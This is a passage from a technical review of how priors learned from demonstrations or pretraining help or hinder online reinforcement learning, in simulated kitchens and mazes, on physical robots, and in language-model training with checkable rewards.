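The score depends on which rewards the critic learns from. With the original rewards, the kettle recordings would score highly because they show the kettle being moved well. Relabelling them with a sparse reward for the microwave task makes every reward zero, so every correct Q-value is also zero. You can tell from these zeros that the recordings contain no success at the new task, but you can also tell that from the average reward, without a critic.

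Recordings that all get zero reward on a task can still differ in how useful they are. Recordings of grasping would get zero for placing an object in a container, and so would recordings that carry the object to the container and stop just before the gripper opens. But a prior trained on the second set would leave the agent with much less to discover.

A skilled demonstrator with the wrong goal can be worse than a random policy. In the maze, SAC learned from a random start, while the agent with a flow prior for the wrong goal never succeeded. Asadulaev and colleagues treat a random policy as the worst case, but this is reasonable only when all the data come from demonstrators with the right goal.

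### Comparing a pretrained policy with its data

Some checks help decide how to use old data, rather than whether the data are good. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) begins with two algorithms that use the same data in opposite ways.

- Warm-Start RL (WSRL) keeps a policy pretrained on the recordings and discards the recordings themselves. The pretrained policy first acts for several thousand steps to collect new data, and then training continues on new data only.
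- RL with Prior Data (RLPD) keeps the recordings and starts from a randomly initialised network. Half of each training batch comes from the recordings and half from new experience.

WSRL did far better than RLPD in a large maze that a simulated ant had to cross, but RLPD did far better on the relocate task, in which a simulated hand has to move an object to a target.

The returns suggest why. About 10 per cent of the recorded attempts at the maze succeeded, but a policy pretrained on them with the Cal-QL algorithm succeeded about 25 per cent of the time. All 36 recorded attempts at relocate succeeded, but a policy pretrained on them the same way succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues therefore propose comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the dataset, and building on whichever is higher. If the two are about equal, either should work about as well.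 The three regimes in the paper's title are the three possible results of this comparison.

#### How often the prediction held

They tested the rule on 21 D4RL datasets with three ways of pretraining a policy, which gives 63 settings, each run with ten random seeds. The main test compared the better of two methods that preserve the pretrained policy with the better of two that keep using the old data, rather than comparing WSRL with RLPD directly. In the first pair, one method collects 5,000 steps of new data before training and the other keeps the penalties used in pretraining. In the second pair, both methods mix old data into every batch, but only one resets the network to random values.

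The prediction was right in 45 of the 63 settings, or 71 per cent. In 15 others, Li and colleagues predicted a difference and found none, or found one where they had predicted a tie. In the remaining 3, the method they expected to lose did better. Always picking the policy would have been right in 27 settings, or 43 per cent, so the returns are informative.

The rule worked best when the two returns clearly differed. It was right in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was better and 19 of the 23 where the data were better, but only 2 of the 8 where they were about equal. The results also depend on what counts as a tie. In the main test, returns less than 0.05 apart counted as ties, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings with that margin, 46 with no margin and 37 with a margin of 0.1.

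The critic's errors may explain why discarding good data is harmful. Li and colleagues tracked these errors on the old data in two representative cases. When the data were better than the policy, training without them made the errors grow very large and the Q-values diverge. When the policy was better, the errors rose much less and the Q-values stayed stable.

However, the recordings and the online task always had the same reward and physics, so the study included no goal mismatch. Recordings of a kettle task and a policy cloned from them would both score zero on opening the microwave. Under the rule, they would tie and either could be used, because the rule compares two ways of using old data and doesn't include the option of using neither. An engineer could add that option by also training an agent from scratch, which would require more practice.

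### Signals during training

Once the agent is practising, each attempt also provides evidence about the prior. Ma and colleagues suggest checking whether old value estimates still fit the new task, whether old data still overlap with new experience, and whether performance is still improving, but they don't test a monitor built on these signals. All three could be useful when the reward is dense, though with a sparse reward they can mislead until the agent has succeeded at least a few times.

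#### Value disagreement

Suppose a critic trained on old data predicts a return of 60 from the current state, but the agent keeps getting 0. If the critic learned from kettle rewards and the current task is the microwave, the gap correctly indicates that the critic doesn't apply. But a good microwave critic could produce the same gap of 60, because the agent may not yet have learned the final pull that the demonstrator always got right.

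If the recordings have no rewards, there is no old critic to compare. New critics trained only on zero rewards are no more informative than the critics that APC's value-based selector uses before the first success.

Learned values can also be unreliable when rewards are available. When Li and colleagues sorted their 63 settings by Q-values instead of measured returns, the share of correct predictions fell from 71 to 51 per cent, and the share that were the opposite of the truth rose from 5 to 30 per cent. This test took place before online training, but it suggests caution about any monitor that relies on a critic rather than on the returns.

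#### Falling overlap

An engineer could measure overlap by training a classifier to distinguish old transitions from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the agent is still behaving like the demonstrator in familiar states. If the classifier is nearly always right, the agent has moved away from the recordings.

If an arm should be opening the microwave but keeps pushing the kettle, the overlap stays high and gives no warning. When the arm pulls the microwave door open, the overlap falls, because no recording shows an open door. It would fall in the same way if the arm flailed in a corner of the kitchen. A dense reward would distinguish progress from flailing, but a sparse reward is zero for both until the door is open far enough to count as success.

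Overlap is more useful for finding states where no evidence supports the prior. A fall in overlap could justify relying less on the prior in those states, even if the engineer can't yet tell whether the agent is improving.

#### Stalled returns

The simplest sign of misalignment is a return that stops rising. It would have worked well in the racing experiment, where the flow-prior agent levelled off far below SAC trained from scratch. This sign is ambiguous when the reward is sparse, because an agent with a good prior also gets zero return early on if the task is hard.

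A prior that gives the agent a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt may be enough to start learning. A rule that discarded the prior after 1,000 failures in a row would discard it about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Waiting for 3,000 failures would reduce the risk to 5 per cent, but an agent with a hopeless prior would then waste 3,000 attempts.

Training a second agent from scratch gives a baseline, but the comparison is informative only once at least one of the two agents has succeeded.

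An obvious remedy is to measure partial progress, since, as Li and colleagues note, a policy with no successes may still regularly reach useful intermediate states. They built approximate progress scores for the sparse-reward tasks, using straight-line distance to the goal in the ant mazes. Sorting the settings by these scores gave 65 per cent correct predictions, compared with 78 per cent for the plain returns on the same tasks. One likely reason is that straight-line distance ignores walls, so an ant stuck behind a wall beside the goal is scored as if it had nearly arrived. A better measure requires more knowledge of the task, and an engineer with that knowledge could put it into the reward.

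### Whether any fixed degree of reliance is best

Ma and colleagues want better signals because, they argue, no fixed degree of reliance on a prior works everywhere. Their evidence is that the same choice can help on one task and hurt on another. They used the same 21 datasets as the three-regimes study and varied three choices, one at a time:

- Starting from pretrained networks or from random ones, with the old data available in both cases.
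- Keeping or dropping a penalty that holds down the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.
- Keeping or discarding the old data during online training.

They ran the second and third comparisons twice and found that the effect of one choice depended on another. For example, the effect of the penalty could change when the old data were also available.

Two other results support them. Asadulaev and colleagues tried 12 relative weights for reward and imitation in TD3+BC. Weighting reward more heavily improved performance on poor datasets but lowered it or left it unchanged on good ones. This independent support is useful because the three-regimes study and the paper by Ma and colleagues share two authors.

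The other result shows that the best method can change during a run, so one chosen early can be wrong for a long run. Where the data were better than the pretrained policy, Li and colleagues measured each method's best return relative to the better of the two starting points. After 50,000 steps, the most conservative method, which kept both the old data and the penalty, was ahead at −0.37, compared with −0.42 for an agent that kept the data but reset its network. After 500,000 steps, the reset agent had reached 0.10 and the conservative one −0.17.

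These reversals show that any fixed level of reliance will sometimes be wrong, but none of the experiments tested whether adjusting reliance in response to a diagnosis during training would work better. The best available estimate of what diagnosis can achieve is the 71 per cent from the three-regimes study, for a check made before online training and without any goal mismatch.

#### Better priors, scale and better benchmarks

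Ma and colleagues also answer the objection that engineers should improve the prior instead of diagnosing it, for instance by collecting larger and more varied datasets. They agree that this helps, but reply that online learning is needed only because the prior doesn't fully solve the task, so the agent will still have to go beyond it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether effort is better spent on improving the prior or diagnosing it. In CEIP's kitchen experiment, a single demonstration was enough to supply a missing subtask. Where somebody can provide such a demonstration, collecting it may be much less work than building a monitor to detect that it is missing.

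A second objection is that larger models will make the problem disappear. Ma and colleagues concede that some large pretrained robot models forget little when they learn new tasks in sequence, but point out that this result depends on a particular combination of model size, fine-tuning method and training algorithm. Removing any one of these made performance collapse. Forgetting is also a different problem from misalignment. A model that never forgets how to move a kettle may still need to learn that it should open the microwave. Larger models could help with misalignment by covering more behaviour, which would make an entirely missing action less likely.

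The third objection is that the field only needs better benchmarks. Ma and colleagues reply that a benchmark shows which method performs best under its own conditions, while an engineer needs to know whether those conditions hold for a particular robot and still hold later in training. This is a fair criticism of rankings that average over many tasks. But the three-regimes rule itself came from benchmark experiments that compared methods across datasets of different quality. A benchmark that varied the demonstrations' goal in the same way could test whether any signal detects a goal mismatch, and how many attempts that takes.

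## Evidence from physical robots and large pretrained models

Most evidence from physical robots and language models consists of reports of what worked. In simulation, Rietz and colleagues could swap one set of kitchen recordings for another and rerun the experiment. Robot time is expensive, so researchers working on hardware usually record the task they want and report how much practice improved the robot. They rarely vary the mismatch on purpose, which makes causes harder to isolate. They also seldom train a robot from scratch for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the demonstrations hurt learning or just failed to help.

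### Flow policies on a robot hand

Yang, Tarasov and colleagues (2026), in *SERNF*, fine-tuned normalizing flows on robots with dexterous hands. Their flow is the policy, and training changes its weights, whereas PARROT's flow is a frozen prior. They first clone successful demonstrations, then train a critic on the recorded attempts, improve the policy using those recordings, and finally let the robot practise.

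To keep the updates conservative, they maximise

Q(s, a) + 0.1 · log π(a_demo|s)

averaged over the policy's own actions a and the recorded actions a_demo. A flow can compute the second term exactly, which is difficult for a diffusion model. This term rewards the policy for keeping the demonstrated actions probable, whereas the KL penalty charges it for taking actions that the reference rarely takes.

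The difference matters when the demonstrations are wrong. Suppose there are two actions, the right one is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the demonstrators always take the wrong one. If the policy takes the wrong action with probability w, the objective with the softer penalty is (1 − w) + 0.1 log w. This is highest at w = 0.1, so the best policy under this objective takes the right action 90 per cent of the time. A KL penalty towards an exact clone of the demonstrators would rule out the right action. But the softer penalty doesn't help the policy discover that the right action is better.

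The table shows success rates over 25 trials for the scissors and 16 for each of the others.

| Task | Clone | After learning from recordings | After practice | Practice attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take scissors from a case and cut tape | 16% | 24% | 84% | 60 |
| Put a rubber duck in a bowl | 75% | 68% | 87% | 15 |
| Two arms: lift a plastic bottle | 6% | 0% | 75% | 371 |
| Two arms: lift a tennis ball | 0% | 19% | 13% | 371 (same attempts) |

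The gain on the scissors task is large. A competing method that fine-tunes a diffusion policy didn't improve on the cloned policy it started from on that task. On the duck task, successes rose only from 12 to 14 in 16 trials, which could easily be chance.

In another task, the hand had to keep turning a cube. It started from a policy that Yang and colleagues had trained in simulation, and at first most attempts failed before one full turn. After 105 minutes of practice, the hand reached 6.25 turns a minute, though an average attempt still covered about one turn.

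These experiments don't test a goal mismatch, because the online task always had the same goal as the demonstrations. The scissors recordings included 50 failures among 121 attempts, but Yang and colleagues cloned only the successes and used the failures to train the critic. The cube task changed the physics, which is closer to a coverage gap.

Yang and colleagues say that their method assumes a competent starting policy and that they haven't studied poor ones. The closest they came was the two-arm task, where the cloned policy almost never succeeded. Practice fixed the robot's failures with the bottle but not with the ball, although 123 demonstrations showed it lifting both. Yang and colleagues suspect that the ball rolls away too easily and that their flow model was too small for actions made up of 48 numbers. A robot can therefore keep failing even when its demonstrations show the right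 task.

### When the critic comes from another world

A robot can also inherit a critic from earlier training. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) found that a wrong critic can destroy a good policy. The study trained SAC agents in simulation and continued training them on an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands and a small race car that has to park. It included more than 100 training runs on hardware.

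The goal was the same in simulation and in the real world, but the physics differed. The four-legged robot also had a deliberate coverage gap, because it practised only a limited range of speeds in simulation. Online learning then made it better at handling unfamiliar commands.

The danger comes from the order in which the networks adapt. The critic has learned what actions are worth in the simulator, so it overrates some of them on the real robot. The actor moves towards the overrated actions, which takes the robot into states that the critic knows even less about. As and colleagues show that, near the point where the critic has settled, its error distorts each actor update by at most

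β · C · qᴹ · e

Here e is the critic's error, q is the fraction of that error left after each critic update, M is the number of critic updates before each actor update, β is the actor's learning rate, and C measures how sensitive the actor is to the critic. If q is 0.9, the critic has 12 per cent of its error left after 20 updates.

They found three common defaults that harmed learning:

- **Updating the actor as often as the critic, at the same learning rate.** No robot improved this way. All three improved when the actor had a lower learning rate and waited for 20 critic updates.
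- **Updating immediately, without first collecting data with the unchanged policy.** Performance suffered on the four-legged robot and the race car, but the arm learned well anyway.
- **Using only new data.** Adding data from earlier runs on the same robot sped up learning on all three. These data made up half of each batch at first, and their share then fell to zero.

The same simulated prior worked when the actor was updated more slowly, so the failed runs don't show that the prior was useless. This explanation applies whenever engineers transfer old Q-values along with old behaviour. It doesn't carry over directly to the maze and kitchen, where the flow prior came without a critic.

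### One demonstration for a generalist robot policy

A generalist robot policy is a large model trained on many tasks, so most of its training data don't show the task at hand. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) started from π₀.₅, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model received one demonstration of a new task and then practised with a sparse reward.

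Their method, MIDAS, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune π₀.₅ on the demonstration and freeze the result.
2. Let this clone act for a while. Use the data to train a critic and a small second network, which at first copies the clone's proposed action.
3. During practice, sample 16 alternatives from the small network, keep the 8 best out of these and the clone's proposal, and adjust them to increase their Q-values.
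4. Train the small network to output the best adjusted action.

The small network outputs a complete action instead of a limited correction, so it can move far from the clone's proposal where necessary.

Kowshik and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from LIBERO-Long and four from RoboCasa, two simulated benchmarks of household tasks. The RoboCasa averages leave out the longest task, loading a dishwasher, on which every method scored zero.

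| Method | LIBERO-Long | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ without a demonstration | 0% | 0% |
| Clone of one demonstration | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Clone steered through its noise (DSRL) | 33.5% | 19.1% |
| Clone retrained on its own successes | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| DICE-RL, a similar method that corrects the clone's actions | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| MIDAS | 91.2% | 89.3% |

#### What the demonstration gave

After one demonstration, the arm usually approached the right objects in the right order but fumbled the grasp or the alignment. The demonstration was this useful only with the pretrained model. A smaller policy without that pretraining never succeeded after cloning the same demonstration, even though it received the exact simulator state instead of images.

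The demonstration also came from the simulator used to test the robot, so it may have helped the model adjust to new cameras and controls as well as a new goal. The scores don't separate these effects. More demonstrations helped cloning on average, and success on LIBERO-Long reached 78.1 per cent after five.

#### What practice added, and what failed without it

The precise movements came from practice. Steering couldn't provide them on average, although it had worked well with π₀ on a task the model could already do about 20 per cent of the time. To find out why, Kowshik and colleagues sampled 33 actions from each method at a critical moment in one task. The steered actions failed and stayed near the clone's samples, with the closest about 0.024 units away. MIDAS succeeded with actions that were all at least 4.5 units from the clone's samples. Thirty-three samples at one moment can't prove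 that the clone would never produce the successful action, but they are consistent with the average scores, which steering didn't change.

When Kowshik and colleagues started practice directly from π₀.₅, without the demonstration, the success rate stayed at 0 per cent throughout training. Learning also failed when they replaced the pretrained image features with a network trained from scratch. On a task with two coffee pots, performance fell when they stopped sampling successful attempts more often than failures. It also fell when they kept penalising the learner for departing from earlier successes, so even correct examples can hold a learner back if it has to keep imitating them.

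On a real two-armed robot, success at sorting two blocks rose from 6 to 10 of 15 trials, and success at placing a knife and a doughnut on a plate rose from 4 to 12. The second task took five to six hours of practice. Only the second gain is large enough to be convincing by itself. Kowshik and colleagues didn't report real-robot results for steering or for a learner without pretraining.

#### A new prior with its own gaps

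Practice made the policy reliable only near the conditions it had practised in. When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects, average success on five simulated tasks fell from 88.7 per cent to zero. Success on three tasks was 64 per cent when they moved objects by up to 5 cm, and 14 per cent when they moved them by up to 20 cm.

These tests used a finished policy, which had no chance to learn the new positions. When Kowshik and colleagues let the robot practise with gradually larger shifts, its success with the coffee pots at 10 cm rose from 23 to 75 per cent, about the same as that of a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. They expect this to work only if the new positions don't require a new kind of movement. If an engineer reused the finished policy as a prior for another task, the new policy would start with the same gaps, even though the finished policy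 had learned from reward.

### Language models as priors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the pretrained model is the prior. Developers often train such models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

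Like an unbounded flow, a language model normally gives every action some probability, but it can learn only from answers it samples. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a group with no correct answer contains no successful reasoning to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, as a way to go beyond the base model's reasoning capacity.

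#### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning raises the first to 100 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but average pass@64 falls from over 99 to 50 per cent.

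Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), they drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and found that only 0 to 1 per cent of problems could be solved by the trained model but not the base model. *What Outcome RL Buys* concludes that reinforcement learning makes models finish their answers and succeed more reliably, but rarely lets them solve new problems. It counts a problem as solved if the model succeeds within eight samples. A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time would fail all eight tries 92 per cent of the time, so this test, if anything, overstates how common new solutions are.

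Training can also remove solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studied 3,000 problems and found that, after ordinary training, the model no longer solved some that the base model could solve occasionally. The losses were concentrated among problems whose correct answers were too rare to appear reliably in small groups of samples.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a model trained to write formal specifications of what programs should do, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. With 256 samples per problem, the final model solved 96.3 per cent of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7 per cent for the model trained only on examples. The final model solved 33 problems that the earlier model did not, and missed one that the earlier model solved.

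This shows a practical gain, but it doesn't show that the 33 solutions were impossible before. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent on it. The gap between the models also narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points as the number of samples doubled from 128 to 256. The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so the original model might have solved some problems that fine-tuning made it less likely to solve.

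A limit on answer length can make a pass@k curve misleading, because a model that seems unable to solve a problem may only have run out of tokens. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on the same 1,000 problems, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per answer. Before reinforcement learning, the lowest limit cut off 30.6 per cent of the model's answers. Whether the data supported a crossing of the two curves depended on the limit.

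These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions the model can already produce more likely. It may do more where the starting model is weak but succeeds often enough to learn. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which long training most expanded the range of solvable problems in such cases.

#### When to keep the KL penalty

Ma and colleagues cite results in which removing the KL penalty improved reasoning on problems with checkable answers. But they describe the penalty as essential when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences.

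When the checker is reliable, an unusual correct answer should get its full reward, and the penalty only makes it harder to adopt. Suppose the base model uses the correct method for a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. By the formula for the penalised optimum, the best policy uses that method 69 per cent of the time at α = 0.1, but only 1.5 per cent at α = 0.2. Without the penalty, it would always use it.

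A learned reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. Suppose it mistakenly gives 5 extra points to a peculiar style that the base model uses with probability e⁻⁶⁰. A learner without a penalty would adopt the style if it found it. At α = 0.1, the penalty for always writing that way is 0.1 × 60 = 6 points, which outweighs the 5 extra points. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the reward is mistaken, so an excellent answer in an equally unusual style would also lose 6 points.

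Checkable rewards don't always make the penalty for moving away from the base model unnecessary, because a checker can have loopholes too. The penalty can also preserve rare correct answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* applied it only to risky problems, training freely on those the base model solved often enough, and kept rare solutions that ordinary training lost. Whether these are worth keeping depends on how people will use the model, since a user who samples one answer gains little from a solution that appears once in 500 attempts.

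#### Poorly matched examples before reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before reinforcement learning, and these examples could concentrate the prior on the wrong behaviours. Indirect evidence suggests that earlier training affects how well reinforcement learning works. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has worked less well on Llama models than on Qwen models. It also cites several papers that stress the importance of mid-training, an extra training stage after initial pretraining. But model families differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that mismatched examples caused the difference.

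Yang and colleagues found an effect of this kind in robots. They added successful attempts from the robot's own practice to the 71 human scissors demonstrations and trained a new clone. It succeeded at grasping in 1 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 for the earlier clone. They suspect that the robot's movements differed too much from the humans'. Ten trials are too few to be sure of the drop, and they didn't continue with reinforcement learning from the worse clone.

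A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on matched examples and another on mismatched examples, then give both identical reinforcement learning. Measuring pass@k before and after the reinforcement learning would show whether the mismatch removed correct answers from the model's samples or only made them take longer to become the most common.

### Where the simulations carry over

The results agree most clearly on learners that never succeed. The generalist robot without a demonstration, the language model whose sampled answers are all wrong and the flow-prior agent in the maze all received rewards that gave almost no information about how to improve. A single correct demonstration was enough for the generalist robot to start learning, much as one supplied the missing kitchen subtask for CEIP. The steered robot resembles the racing car with a flow prior, since both had to act through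 a frozen model and stayed close to that model's original performance.

Each kitchen flow modelled a single task, whereas a generalist policy has learned many behaviours. A demonstration may only need to make the relevant ones more likely. The kitchen results could therefore exaggerate the danger of pretraining on other tasks. They may be a better guide to what happens after someone fine-tunes a broad model heavily on one wrong task.

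Attempts are also harder to collect on a robot than from a language model. A behaviour with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of appearing in 256 samples from a language model, but only a 45 per cent chance of appearing in the 60 practice attempts of the scissors task. The same prior could therefore be adequate for a language model but inadequate for a robot.

Language-model training also changes the prior's weights, so its results are more relevant to priors used as starting points or in reference penalties than to frozen flows. Developers also don't train a comparable language model from random weights by reinforcement learning alone, so the pass@k studies can't show harm as the maze experiment did, where an agent with a prior did worse than one without. The harm in these studies is that the model loses during training something the prior could already do.
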